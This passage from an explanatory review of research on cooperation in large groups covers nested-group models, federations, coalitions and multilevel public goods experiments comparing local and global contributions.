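| Groups with at least one player who always rejected such near-complete proposals | 42% | 77% | 90% |

The near-complete proposals failed mainly because a minority rejected them on principle. About 20% of players always voted against binding themselves while others stayed out, although nearly all of them voted in favour when everyone had volunteered. They seem to have objected to outsiders earning 11 points more than they did. The share of objectors did not change detectably with group size, but larger groups had more voters, so at least one objector was more likely to be among them. If each volunteer has a 20% chance of being an objector, the chance that a proposal with one outsider has no objectors is 51% (0.8³) in a group of four, 21% (0.8⁷) in a group of eight and 9% (0.8¹¹) in a group of 12.

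Rejecting an incomplete agreement could still be useful if it persuaded outsiders to join. After such a rejection, an outsider volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, compared with 28% in the larger groups. The existing volunteers also had to stay, and each did about 90% of the time. If these decisions were independent, a rejected proposal with one outsider would be followed by a complete agreement in the next round about 29% of the time in groups of four, and 11% to 12% of the time in the larger groups.

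The results for groups of eight and 12 are similar, so most of the decline occurred between four and eight. The printed instructions for groups of 12 give an MPCR of 0.15, although the stated multiplier of 2.4 implies 0.2. This is probably a misprint, but if players used 0.15 in their calculations, agreements would have looked less attractive to them. This problem does not affect the comparison between groups of four and eight.

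These findings apply most directly to agreements that need everyone's consent. A majority vote would stop one objector from blocking a deal, but Detemple and Kosfeld point out that many groups lack an authority to impose the majority's decision. The findings also depend on the type of good. If the MPCR had stayed at 0.6, two people could have profitably bound themselves in a group of any size, earning 11 points each even if nobody joined them. A large group could then have started with an agreement among a few members.

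The players also could not talk, so nobody could plead with an outsider or reassure an objector. Boczon and colleagues' games with an explicit way to coordinate suggest that communication may help groups of this size. But it takes longer in larger groups. If every member speaks for two minutes, a meeting takes eight minutes with four people and 80 minutes with 40. There is much less evidence on how communication changes with group size than there is on punishment.

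### Rules that outlast a small beginning

A large group may not have to agree on its rules from scratch. Powers and Lehmann, in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, simulated groups that make rules while small and then grow, with the shift from hunter-gatherer bands to farming settlements with shared irrigation in mind. In their model, people live in separate places connected by migration. Some keep to themselves, while others join a social group, where they either contribute to a common fund or free-ride. Each person has a preferred share of the fund to spend on punishing free-riders, and the group combines these preferences into a rule. The rest of the fund pays for improvements, such as irrigation, that allow more people to live there.

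People who made rules could spread through a population of loners only if groups started small. Once the rules were in place, cooperation raised output, groups grew, and punishment kept free-riding in check even in very large groups. Under the most successful rules, groups spent just enough on punishment to make free-riding unprofitable and put the rest into growth. These groups sent out more migrants, who carried the rules elsewhere.

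The model leaves out some of the difficulties that appear in the experiments. The common fund pays for punishment, so members cannot leave the cost to one another, and the fund grows with the group. Agreement does not become harder as the group grows, because each member pays a fixed cost for negotiating the rules and the group combines preferences instead of needing a unanimous vote. In the model, a group can therefore keep its institutions after growing too large to have founded them, provided that the cost of running them stays the same per member.

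### Paying someone to watch

Another way to pay for punishment is to give the job to one person in return for a share of what the group produces. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) models when people would prefer this to watching one another. In its main example, contributing costs 1 and produces a benefit of 2 that the group shares equally. After each round, there is a 90% chance of another. Watching one member costs 0.05 per round, and punishing one costs 0.15.

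Suppose one person in a group starts watching everyone and punishing free-riders, who then contribute in every later round. With these numbers, that person does better than in a group where nobody contributes, but only if the group has 13 or fewer members. If watching and punishing cost twice as much, the limit is seven. Even in groups within the limit, members who contribute but leave the watching to others earn more than those who watch, so the number of watchers tends to fall.

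A leader has a stronger incentive to secure contributions than an ordinary member because the leader receives a fixed percentage of everything the group produces, while the member gets only 1/n of each contribution. The leader resembles the largest member of Olson's privileged group, whose stake is big enough to make contributing worthwhile. In the example, a leader of willing contributors breaks even by taking 2.5% of the output, and members still gain as long as the leader takes less than 50%. Neither figure depends on group size. One leader also needs only 100 checks per round to watch 100 members, compared with 9,900 if the members all watch one another.

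Competition between would-be leaders should push the leader's share of output down until leading pays no better than following. In the example, that share is about 7% with ten followers and 3% with 100. But if members cannot easily replace their leader, the leader can take nearly half, leaving them hardly better off than if nobody cooperated. The model assumes that watching each member takes the same effort in a group of any size, but a leader of 10,000 people would need deputies, who would also have to be watched.

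Hooper and colleagues find some support in small societies. Inuit whaling crews of 7 to 10 men in northern Alaska had a formal captain, who also managed how shares were distributed. The nearby Mackenzie Inuit, who hunted smaller whales from one-man kayaks and kept whatever they harpooned, had much weaker leadership. This fits the theory, but the crews may have needed a captain more to direct the hunt than to catch shirkers, and the kayakers had less to free-ride on. In laboratory experiments, Balliet and colleagues found no difference between the effects of penalties from a central authority and from fellow players. A leader's advantage therefore seems to come from who bears the cost of punishment rather than from how people respond to it.

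Having a leader is different from having a nested structure, because a leader has authority over others, whereas nesting implies nothing about authority. A whaling crew can have a captain without being divided into smaller units, and a town can be divided into neighbourhoods without anyone being in charge. Many organisations have both leaders and smaller units, which makes it easy to credit one with the effects of the other. Large irrigation systems, for example, may not need a powerful manager, despite their size. Hooper and colleagues cite a review by the archaeologist Timothy Earle, who found that people often built very large systems piece by piece and that individual households then maintained them.

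## How could dividing a group into nested units help?

Large groups struggle to cooperate partly because each member has too many people to watch, persuade or influence. If the group is made up of small units, and members mostly affect the people near them, each member may in effect belong to a much smaller group. Glance and Huberman built this idea into their model of critical group size. In other theories, small units help by putting social pressure on their members, by starting a movement that others join, or by growing faster than less cooperative units. These theories differ mainly in how much of a contribution's benefit they assume stays within the contributor's own unit.

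### Counting distant members as less than one

Glance and Huberman picture the group as a tree whose smallest branches end in clusters of people. The distance d between two people is 0 if they share a cluster, 1 if their clusters meet at the next fork up, 2 if they meet one fork higher, and so on. To any given member, someone at distance d counts as

1/a^d

of a person, where a is a scaling factor. Adding up everyone in this way, including the member, gives the rescaled size of the group.

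Their example is air pollution. Smoke from a neighbour's compost heap bothers people more than smoke from across town, and traffic in a town affects its residents more than it affects people miles away. The neighbourhood, town, county, state and world form successive layers.

If 16 people are divided into four clusters of four and a = 4, each member counts the 4 people in their own cluster fully and the other 12 as a quarter each, so the rescaled size is 4 + 12/4 = 7. The rescaled size is also 7 for 27 people divided into three branches, each with three clusters of three, if a = 3. Each member counts the 3 people in their own cluster fully, the 6 in the other clusters in their branch as a third each, and the 18 in the other branches as a ninth each, which gives 3 + 6/3 + 18/9 = 7.

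If the group of 27 joins two others like it, the 54 newcomers count as 1/27 each and add only 2 to the rescaled size. Every further tripling also adds 2. To see how this affects cooperation, suppose members look 10 time steps ahead (H = 10) and reconsider once per step (α = 1), and contributing has a cost of 1 and produces a benefit of 2.5. As in the flat group, which has no subgroups, members contribute if the fraction they see cooperating exceeds a threshold, which is (size − 2.5)/15 in this example. Cooperation is impossible above the critical size of 17.5.

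| People | Threshold in a flat group | Rescaled size when nested in threes | Threshold when nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.43 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 27 | impossible | 7 | 0.30 |
| 81 | impossible | 9 | 0.43 |
| 6,561 | impossible | 17 | 0.97 |

Nesting therefore raises the largest group that could sustain cooperation from 17 people to 6,561, but the group must grow by adding new units, not by making existing units much larger. If the group of 27 reaches 81 because each of its nine clusters grows from three members to nine, its rescaled size is 9 + 18/3 + 54/9 = 21, which is above the limit of 17, and cooperation is impossible.

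### How cooperation spreads from three neighbours

Suppose that only three of the 27 people cooperate, all in one cluster. In a flat group, everyone would see 3/27, or 11%, and cooperation could not last even if all 27 joined in. In the nested group, the three cooperators see 3/7, or 43%, above their threshold of 30%, so they keep cooperating. Members of the two neighbouring clusters see 1/7, or 14%, and people in the other branches see about 5%.

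The neighbours would not join if they saw the situation accurately, so cooperation spreads only through mistakes. Suppose 3% of attempts to contribute fail and defectors contribute by accident 3% of the time. In about 4% of observations, a member of a neighbouring cluster then sees enough cooperation to join, usually because someone in their own cluster and someone further away both contributed by accident.

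Once one member of a neighbouring cluster has joined, the others in that cluster are much easier to persuade. They see 29% cooperation (2/7), just short of the threshold, so one accidental contribution anywhere else is enough to reach it. They see enough cooperation in about 45% of observations. When two members are cooperating, their cluster sees 43%, as the original three did.

After all nine people in the branch have joined, members of the other branches count them as 9/9 = 1 cooperator out of 7. The neighbouring clusters saw the same proportion at the start, so the process can repeat on a larger scale. In a simulation of this case, Glance and Huberman found that cooperation spread from one cluster to its neighbours and then to all 27 people.

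The same mistakes can destroy the original cluster before anyone joins it. Each of the three cooperators sees too little cooperation in about 4% of observations, and if one gives up, the other two see only 29% cooperation. Glance and Huberman's claim that such a cluster can keep cooperating almost indefinitely therefore seems too optimistic at this rate of error. The result also depends heavily on how far ahead members look. If they look 11 steps ahead instead of 10, the threshold falls to 27%, so two cooperators are enough to keep a cluster going, and each of the three sees too little cooperation in only about 0.3% of observations.

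Even cooperation among all 27 people can end. Eventually enough contributions will fail at about the same time to push one cluster below its threshold, and defection can then spread from there. Glance and Huberman conclude that any fixed structure eventually ends in general defection, even when its rescaled size is below the critical size.

This conclusion fits some sizes better than others. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation is the more stable state of a flat group only if the threshold is below one half, which here means a size below 10. If nested groups behave like flat groups of their rescaled size, those with rescaled sizes between 10 and 17.5 should eventually settle into defection. A group with a rescaled size of 7 might occasionally collapse, but should recover and spend most of its time cooperating.

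### What the discount assumes

Most of this improvement comes from the discount that Glance and Huberman assume for distant members. They could mean that a contribution benefits distant people less or that people pay less attention to what distant members do, and these interpretations have very different consequences.

Suppose the discount applies to benefits. A contribution that costs 1 still produces 2.5 in total, but each person in the contributor's cluster gets 0.36 of it, each person in a neighbouring cluster gets 0.12 and each person in another branch gets 0.04. The cluster's three members get back a total of 1.07 from each contribution, so if all three cooperate, each gains slightly even if nobody outside the cluster cooperates. In a flat group of 27, everyone would get 0.09 from each contribution, and if only three people cooperated, each would lose 0.72 per time step.

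More generally, a unit can profit from cooperating alone if

members of the unit × what each gets back per token contributed > 1.

Nesting helps here mainly because it raises the contributor's own return (the MPCR) from 0.09 to 0.36, the same as in a flat group of seven. An experiment comparing this nested group with a flat group of the same size could not separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the higher return.

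If the discount describes only attention, and everyone benefits equally from each contribution, the three cooperators may still see mostly one another, but each loses 0.72 per time step while no one else cooperates. They would continue only if they believed that the other 24 people would eventually follow. This belief was already doubtful in flat groups, and it is harder to defend when people pay little attention to distant clusters.

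The model fits smoke from a compost heap well because most of the smoke stays nearby. It doesn't fit carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a street that cuts its emissions gets almost none of the benefit. Glance and Huberman use clean air as an example of both a local problem and a global one, but their discount describes only the local part.

The discount also has to be steep. If distant members in the groups of three counted as 1/2^d of a person instead of 1/3^d, the rescaled size would be 10.5 for 27 people, 17.25 for 81 (just below the critical size) and about 27 for 243. The largest group that could sustain cooperation would be 81 people instead of 6,561, because each further level has three times as many people but each counts half as much.

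### Federations of small groups

Mancur Olson thought that small units could help provide even a good that reaches everyone, because friends can put pressure on one another. Someone who leaves the work to friends may save money but lose their respect or stop being invited to the club. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, he treats this social pressure as a selective incentive, since a group can snub one person and welcome another.

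Olson argued that social pressure generally works only where members can meet face to face, and that members of a large group have little reason to resent one free-rider. In his example, the farmer who sells the most does the most to lower the price for everyone else, yet the neighbours usually admire that farmer most.

The exception is what Olson called a federal group, made up of many small groups that each have a reason to join the larger one. If the central organisation provides a service to the small groups, they may use social pressure to get their members to contribute to the common goal.

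Social pressure within subgroups can support a group-wide effort only if the central organisation has something to offer the subgroups that it can withhold. Suppose 5,000 workers form 100 local unions. A local that pays its share towards a national campaign bears the whole cost of that share but gets about a hundredth of the benefit it produces, so the locals face a social dilemma of their own. Social pressure inside a local can make its members pay, but it gives the local as a whole no reason to support the campaign.

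The history of American unions partially supports Olson's account. The first were small local unions in trades such as printing, shoemaking and building, and viable national unions took more than half a century to follow. Some early locals were also social clubs, which gave workers another reason to join. Locals had several reasons to federate. For example, employers who paid union wages could lose business to those who did not, and workers who moved to a new town wanted a union that could help them get a job there.

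But Olson thought compulsory membership was by far the most important reason large national unions survived. Their history is therefore better evidence that small groups can start an organisation than that a federation can sustain one without coercion. Olson also rejected a suggestion by the sociologist George Homans that civilisations could last longer by keeping some features of small groups. He replied that small groups succeed mainly because their members have more to gain from contributing, and that a large group cannot reproduce this incentive by copying their methods.

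Following a suggestion by the organisation scholar Herbert Simon, Bendor and Mookherjee combined small units with a central authority in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. Members reciprocated within their units, while the authority handed out rewards and penalties. When members could not observe one another perfectly, this arrangement was more stable than reciprocity alone and often produced more cooperation than central control alone.

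The earlier example of 100 people shows why both parts may be necessary. Suppose again that contributing costs 1 and returns 0.025 to each of the 100, and that 1% of contributions fail by accident. The chance of a round without mistakes is 37% in the whole group but 90% in a unit of ten, so reciprocity breaks down less often in the small unit. But the ten members together get back only 0.25 from each contribution, so they would lose money if they cooperated only with one another. A unit would need at least 40 members to break even.

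A central authority could close this gap by paying each unit at least 0.75 for every contribution its members make. The members would then have a common interest in contributing, and could deal with free-riders among themselves. The authority would only need to know each unit's total contribution, not each person's.

Later work disputed how much the centre adds. *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action* corrected how the model treated who stays in the group. A central authority that can detect and replace untalented members gradually improves the workforce, whereas a decentralised group keeps the same mix. Bendor and Mookherjee (1997), in *Comparing Centralized and Decentralized Institutions*, accepted the correction but replied that the error mattered only when monitoring was perfect. If they are right, the argument for combining small units with a centre still holds,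 because it depends on monitoring being imperfect.

### Coalitions that start a larger movement

Small groups can also help a large group start cooperating. Centola (2013), in *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, objected that many network models assume people share the good only with their immediate neighbours. The size of the whole population then has no effect on each person's decision, so the problem Olson raised disappears. Rescaled size does not remove the effect of population size entirely, but it nearly does when 6,561 people count as 17.

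In Centola's model, everyone benefits from the good, and each contribution adds more than the last until the good is half complete, and less after that. Centola simulated 1,000 people who valued the complete good at 600 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. Contributing cost 1, but a lone contribution was worth only about 0.33 to the average person, so nobody would go first.

People could, however, form coalitions whose members contributed only if all of them agreed. Coalition size matters because each member compares the cost of contributing with what their contribution adds to the others'. By Centola's formula, the seventh contribution is worth more than its cost only to people who value the good above about 1,140. Only three or four people in 1,000 can be expected to do so, too few for a coalition of seven. The eighth contribution adds slightly more, so it is worth its cost to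 anyone who values the good above about 1,055. In the simulation, ten people did, so a coalition of eight could form.

Once the eight have contributed, about 30 people, including those eight, would gain by making the next contribution. After 30 contributions, nearly everyone in the population would gain by adding one. Participation then grows until further contributions add too little to be worthwhile, and many people never need to contribute.

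The number of people needed to start cooperation depends on how much crowding reduces the value of the shared good. If each contribution is worth proportionately less as the population grows, the initial coalition must include about half the population. If crowding has a much smaller effect, 8 to 25 people can start a movement among 20,000.

The eight also have to find one another. Centola placed the 1,000 people on a grid where each could form coalitions only with 24 neighbours, and varied homophily, here meaning how similar neighbours were in how much they valued the good. With strong homophily, coalitions of eight succeeded in more than 80% of the simulations. Without it, coalitions of four or more always failed, because people who valued the good highly rarely had enough neighbours who did too.

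Larger coalitions did worse with links to distant parts of the network. When Centola replaced the local links with random ones, the success rate of coalitions of eight fell to almost zero, even with strong homophily. A keen person might still know several others, but they no longer knew one another. For coalitions of two, random links made little difference or helped slightly, since each person needed only one partner.

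These results apply only to goods with increasing returns. Centola points out that no critical mass can form in a standard n-person prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff however many others cooperate. In the increasing-returns model, the coalition gets contributions started, and once about 30 people have contributed, most of the others do better by contributing too. The situation then no longer meets Dawes's definition of a social dilemma. A strike or protest may work like this, unlike a linear public goods game, because it becomes more effective and safer as people join.

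### Groups that grow and split

In the models above, people cooperate because of what they see, expect or agree on, but small units could also favour cooperation if people inherited their behaviour. In a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, individuals are either cooperators or defectors and play a prisoner's dilemma within their own group. Those who earn more have more offspring, who join the same group and behave like their parent.

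When a group reaches its maximum size, it sometimes splits in two, and another group chosen at random disappears. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside a mixed group. But groups with more cooperators earn more, grow faster and split more often, so they gradually replace the others. If the game has only a small effect on reproduction and groups rarely split, selection favours cooperation when

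b/c > 1 + n/m,

where b is the benefit of cooperating, c is its cost, n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups.

By this formula, the benefit must be more than 1.1 times the cost if 1,000 individuals live in 100 groups of ten, but more than 11 times the cost if they live in ten groups of 100. Small groups weaken the defectors' advantage because chance has more influence on which type takes over. When there are many groups, chance has less influence on which groups replace the others.

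Groups must also remain different for this to work. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, a more recent model of groups that split, explains in its discussion that when members move between groups often enough, all the groups come to have a similar mix and the population behaves as if it had no groups. *Super-Additive Cooperation* likewise reports that competition between groups often does not favour cooperation because the groups are too similar. It also finds that repeated interaction alone does not reliably support cooperation when people can choose how much to cooperate.

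Subdivision can also either help or hinder reciprocity, depending on the benefit of cooperating. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), each player has a repeated prisoner's dilemma with every other member of their group. The researchers kept the population at 120 and varied the number of groups. Dividing the population increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was 1.5, reduced it when the benefit was 3 and made no difference when it was 6.

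Competition between groups may matter less for cooperation if people can respond to one another. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* describes simulations of public goods games in which players chose among 27 rules for responding to the group's average contribution. One rule that could reach full cooperation without being exploited came to dominate, and changing the group size, the migration rate or the frequency of conflict between groups did not alter this. When players could only contribute a fixed amount, selection within groups eliminated cooperation.

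### Which mechanisms reach the whole group?

The theories assign different roles to the small unit and place the costs on different people.

| | Who responds to whom | Who bears the cost | What makes cooperation spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance and Huberman | Members respond to the cooperation they see, mostly nearby | Each contributor | Neighbours see more cooperation and join |
| Olson's federal group | Members respond to friends, and units respond to the centre | Contributors, and friends who apply pressure | The centre offers units something they want |
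| Bendor and Mookherjee | Members respond to their own unit and to the centre | Contributors, and whoever pays for the centre | Central rewards and penalties |
| Centola | Coalition members respond to one another, and others to the total | The coalition first, then those who follow | Early contributions make later ones more valuable |
| Traulsen and Nowak | Nobody responds, because behaviour is inherited | Cooperators, who have fewer offspring than defectors in their group | Cooperative groups split more often |

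The hardest case for all of them is a linear good that benefits everyone equally, as in the standard public goods game. Glance and Huberman's three neighbours lose money on it while they cooperate alone. Centola's coalition cannot make later contributions more valuable. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperators benefit only their own group. If the benefits reached every group equally, cooperative groups would no longer grow faster than the rest.

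Only the theories that rely on separate rewards or penalties still apply in this case. A friend's disapproval hurts just as much whether the good is a clean street or a stable climate, and a central authority can pay a unit for helping people far away. But the members of a small unit may prefer to use their influence over one another to benefit the unit, even at the larger group's expense.

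## Do small units help the larger group or compete with it?

People who belong to a small unit inside a larger group often have to choose which to help. A household with £50 to give can put it towards a playground on its own street or a park for the whole town.

Experimenters study this choice in a nested social dilemma, also known as a multilevel public goods game. Each player divides tokens among a private account, a local good that only their own subgroup shares, and a global good that every player shares. "Global" just means the whole group, which usually has between 6 and 12 members. If a player has 10 tokens and puts c into the local good and C into the global one,

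payoff = 10 − c − C + α × (the subgroup's contributions to its local good) + β × (everyone's contributions to the global good),

where α and β are the marginal per capita returns (MPCRs) of the local and global goods.

*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) describes a game of this kind with 12 players in three subgroups of four. The local MPCR is 1/2 and the global one is 1/4. The table shows who benefits from a single token.

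| Where the token goes | The giver gets | The three others in the subgroup get, in total | The eight outsiders get, in total | Everyone together gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local good | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Global good | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |

Each player ends up with 10 tokens if everyone keeps everything, 20 if everyone gives to the local goods and 30 if everyone gives to the global good. But if one subgroup switches to its local good while the other eight players still give to the global one, each of its members gets 40 and each outsider gets 20. Someone who gives to the local good is therefore cooperating with three people while free-riding on the other eight.

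When contributions to a global good rise, the extra tokens can come from private accounts or from local goods. Total cooperation increases only in the first case, but the second can also make everyone better off if the global good has the higher multiplier.

### Extra cooperation or the same cooperation moved?

Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel public goods game*, tested this online with 802 British participants, who each played once in anonymous groups of eight split into two subgroups of four. The local MPCR was always 0.6. Some players had no global good, and the others had one with an MPCR of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 or 0.60. The contributions in the table come from the paper's fitted trend lines, and the earnings are derived from those lines and the paper's measure of efficiency.

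| Global MPCR | Global multiplier | Tokens to local good | Tokens to global good | Total given, out of 10 | Average earnings | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No global good | – | 6.1 | – | 6.1 | 18.6 | 24 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 24 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 24 |
| 0.45 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 30.9 | 48 |

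As the global MPCR rose from 0.15 to 0.60, players gave about 1.9 more tokens to the global good and 1.5 fewer to the local one. Total giving rose by only 0.4 tokens, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra giving to the global good therefore replaced giving to the local good.

Adding a global good raised total contributions from 6.1 tokens to 7.3, even when the global good was worse than the local one in every respect. But players ended up poorer, because they moved some of their tokens from the local good, which multiplied them by 2.4, to the global good, which multiplied them by 1.2.

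One explanation for the increase in giving is that some people spread their tokens over whatever options they have. Someone who divides 10 tokens equally between a private account and one good gives 5, but with two goods the same person gives a total of 6.7. The increase was no longer statistically significant among players who did well on the comprehension questions, which fits this explanation better than a change in generosity. But these players still gave something to the inferior global good, so they may have cared about including everyone.

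Earlier experiments give conflicting evidence about where the extra global contributions come from. Blackwell and McKee (2003), in *Only for my own neighborhood?*, used groups of 12 divided into subgroups of four, with a local MPCR of 0.3 and several global MPCRs starting at 0.1. According to Catola and colleagues, a higher global MPCR raised total contributions without reducing local ones. However, Fellner and Lünser (2008), in *Cooperation in local and global groups*, point out that Blackwell and McKee had only one independent observation per treatment. Players who interact over many rounds influence one another, so each group counts as one observation, and one group per treatment is weak evidence that a difference would recur.

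In *Leveling up?*, Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019) ran a one-shot game with more than 600 people in Germany, using real neighbourhoods as the subgroups. Doubling the marginal per capita return (MPCR) of the global good from 0.25 to 0.5, to match that of the local good, increased global contributions but left total contributions unchanged. Catola and colleagues report the same pattern in a laboratory experiment by Chakravarty and Fonseca, who formed subgroups using a task about paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. Chakravarty and Fonseca also found that adding a local good to an existing global one raised total contributions.

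Adding a local good had a different effect in a recent experiment with all-or-nothing goods. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025), 171 online groups of six played for 20 rounds. Each group had two subgroups of three. In every round, each player could keep one coin or invest it. If at least four of the six invested in the global good, all six got 2 coins. If at least two of the three in a subgroup invested in its local good, those three got 2 coins.

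Players invested in the global good 68% of the time when it was the only good, but 45% of the time when they could also invest in a local one. They kept their coin about as often in both cases (32% and 28%), so the local good mostly drew investment away from the global one.

Players earned less with a local good, even though it made higher earnings possible. With only the global good, the best outcome is for four players to invest and two to keep their coins, which pays an average of 2.33 coins per round. With both goods, four players can invest globally while the other two invest in the same local good, which pays an average of 3. Over the whole game, players earned an average of 34.6 coins without the local good and 32.4 with it. Groups met the global target less often with a local good (43% of rounds, compared with 71% without one) because players had to agree on which good to support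 as well as on whether to invest.

When Pilgrim and colleagues increased the global reward from 2 coins to 2.5, global investment recovered to 61%. Players still kept their coins 27% of the time, so the extra global investment again came from the local good.

| Experiment | Players in subgroup and whole group | Local MPCR | Global MPCR | Total contributions when the global good paid relatively more |
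|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and McKee | 4 in 12 | 0.3 | 0.1 and higher | Rose |
| Fellner and Lünser | 4 in 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.3 | Fell from 61% to 52% |
| Chakravarty and Fonseca | 3 in 6 | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.4 | No clear change |
| Gallier and colleagues | 4 in 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.5 | No clear change |
| Catola and colleagues | 4 in 8 | 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.6 | No clear change |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 3 in 6 | All-or-nothing good | All-or-nothing good | No clear change |

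How people got their money may also matter. In one treatment of *Real effort in the multilevel public goods game* (2024), members of both subgroups did a preliminary task. They gave less to the global good than players who had done no task, but just as much to the local one.

### Why cooperation retreats to the small unit

Fellner and Lünser's experiment is the only one in the table in which total contributions fell, and it shows how this can happen over time. In it, 128 students in Bonn played 20 rounds in fixed groups of eight, each made up of two subgroups of four, with 20 points per player per round. After each round, players saw what every member of their own subgroup had given to the local good, with the highest contribution highlighted, but only the total and average given to the global good.

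When the global MPCR was 0.2, both goods had a multiplier of 1.6. Players gave an average of 10.9 points to the local good and 1.4 to the global one, and global contributions quickly fell to almost nothing. When the global MPCR was 0.3, the global good's multiplier was 2.4, and players gave an average of 4.6 points to the local good and 5.7 to the global one. They favoured the global good at first, but contributions to it fell throughout the game, and by the second half the local good was receiving slightly more. Local contributions did not decline until the last round.

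Players seem to have tried the more productive global good first and then fallen back on the good they could sustain. The failed attempt reduced their earnings to about 64% of the maximum when the global return was higher, compared with 86% when the two goods were equally productive. They still earned more in absolute terms because the global good paid better. The translated instructions give the higher global MPCR as 0.4, but the reported earnings fit 0.3.

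The local good had a smaller group, gave each contributor more back and let members see one another's contributions, so the experiment cannot show which of these made it last. The version published in 2014 looked more closely at information. Catola and colleagues report that higher returns sustained global contributions in that version only if players also received feedback on what others had given. They also classify it as an experiment in which total contributions rose with the global return, unlike in the 2008 version.

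Punishment can have a similar effect to information because it lets members respond to a particular person in the other subgroup. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (Kitakaji and Inaba, 2026), 120 students in Japan played 20 rounds in groups of six, each split into two subgroups of three. A token put into the local good returned 2/3 to each of the three subgroup members, or 2 in total, while a token put into the global good returned 1/2 to each of the six group members, or 3 in total. In half of the groups, players could pay 1 point to deduct 3 from any of the other five players.

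| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 53% | 25% |
| Given to the local good | 26% | 31% |
| Given to the global good | 21% | 44% |

Here the local good did not shrink, so the additional global contributions came from private accounts. Players punished members of the two subgroups about equally. They were harshest on people who gave little to the global good, and players outside a subgroup hardly cared how much its members gave to its local good.

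With punishment, however, some groups settled on the global good and others on their local goods, a difference the averages don't show. Punishment penalizes members who break whatever rule their group adopts, but members first have to agree whether to help the subgroup or everyone. Based on the reported averages, the extra contributions were worth about 20 points per player per round, and fees and fines destroyed about 11. The remaining gain was not statistically reliable with only ten groups in each condition.

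*Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments*, by Otten and colleagues, reports that punishment was less effective in nested games than in games with a single good. They attribute this to disagreement about which good people ought to support. Kitakaji and Inaba say that punishment helped only players who had already played a standard public goods game. They suggest that cooperation was harder to achieve in their game, which may have made players readier to rely on punishment.

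### How much of this is loyalty?

Players often give more to the local good than to the larger group's. In *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*, Blackwell and McKee (2010) found this among participants from the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, although the amounts differed between countries. Players may be loyal to their subgroup, but the local good is also usually cheaper and safer to support.

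Suppose the local MPCR is 0.6 with four players and the global MPCR is 0.3 with eight, so both goods have a multiplier of 2.4. A player who gives 10 tokens to the local good loses 4 and recovers this loss if each of the three others gives about 2.2 tokens. A player who gives 10 tokens to the global good loses 7 and recovers this loss only if each of the seven others gives about 3.3. A player might therefore choose the local good even without any attachment to the subgroup.

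Catola and colleagues' participants preferred the local good with exactly these returns, even though they were anonymous strangers who knew nothing about their subgroup. Gallier and colleagues' participants shared a neighbourhood with their subgroup but did not show this preference when the multipliers were equal. If loyalty were the main cause, the neighbours should have shown the stronger preference.

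A cleaner test gives the local and global goods the same MPCR. A token then returns the same amount to the giver from either good, and the only difference is that the local good excludes the other subgroup. Chakravarty and Fonseca found that people still gave to the local good, and interpreted this as a sign of loyalty. But anonymous players in Catola and colleagues' study also gave the local good about 3 of their 10 tokens, so habit, or spreading tokens over the options, could explain at least part of the result.

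Experiments that change how people see the group provide better evidence for loyalty. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, studied nested dilemmas in which people could think of themselves as individuals, as members of a subgroup or as members of the whole. Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, cite that work as evidence that drawing attention to subgroups weakens cooperation in the larger group. Their own experiment found the same effect. People invested in a shared good 73% of the time if they believed they were similar to everyone in their group of six, and 57% of the time if they believed they were similar to only two of the others. The game had no local good, so people cannot have been investing in one instead.

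In the standard nested game, people who give to the local good only deprive outsiders of a benefit. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) added a way to help one's own subgroup that directly hurt the other one. People were less willing to help their subgroup when doing so caused harm.

Attachment to the larger group does not have to replace attachment to the smaller one. Buchan and colleagues ran the 12-player game described above with about 200 adults in each of six countries: Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each token was worth the equivalent of $0.50. The subgroup was four people from the same area, and the other eight players came from two unnamed countries. The team reported in 2009 that people in more globalised countries were more likely to contribute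 to the world account.

Grimalda and colleagues later used the same data to ask whether people who identified with the world neglected their own community. Participants had rated how attached they felt to their local community, their country and the world. Those who identified more strongly with the world gave more at every level, including in a game with only a local good. Those who identified more strongly with their local community did not give more at any level, and those who identified more strongly with their country tended to give less, especially locally. People who identified strongly with the world also expected others to contribute more, and overestimated contributions to the world account.

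These are correlations, so generous people may be more likely to say that they feel close to humanity. Still, they are evidence against the idea that concern is limited like money, so that caring about a larger group leaves less for a smaller one.

Pilgrim and colleagues measured identification before the game and after every fifth round by asking players to drag a circle labelled "Me" towards a circle representing each group. Players who felt closer to the global group than to their subgroup were more likely to invest globally in the first round. Success then made players feel closer to whichever group had met its targets more often. If there was a local good, players also felt more distant from the other subgroup before anyone had made a decision. They rated their closeness to it at about 47 to 50 out of 100, compared with 63 when there was only a global good. The rules of the game alone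 therefore seem to have made players see the other subgroup more as a competitor.

### Does local cooperation spread upwards?

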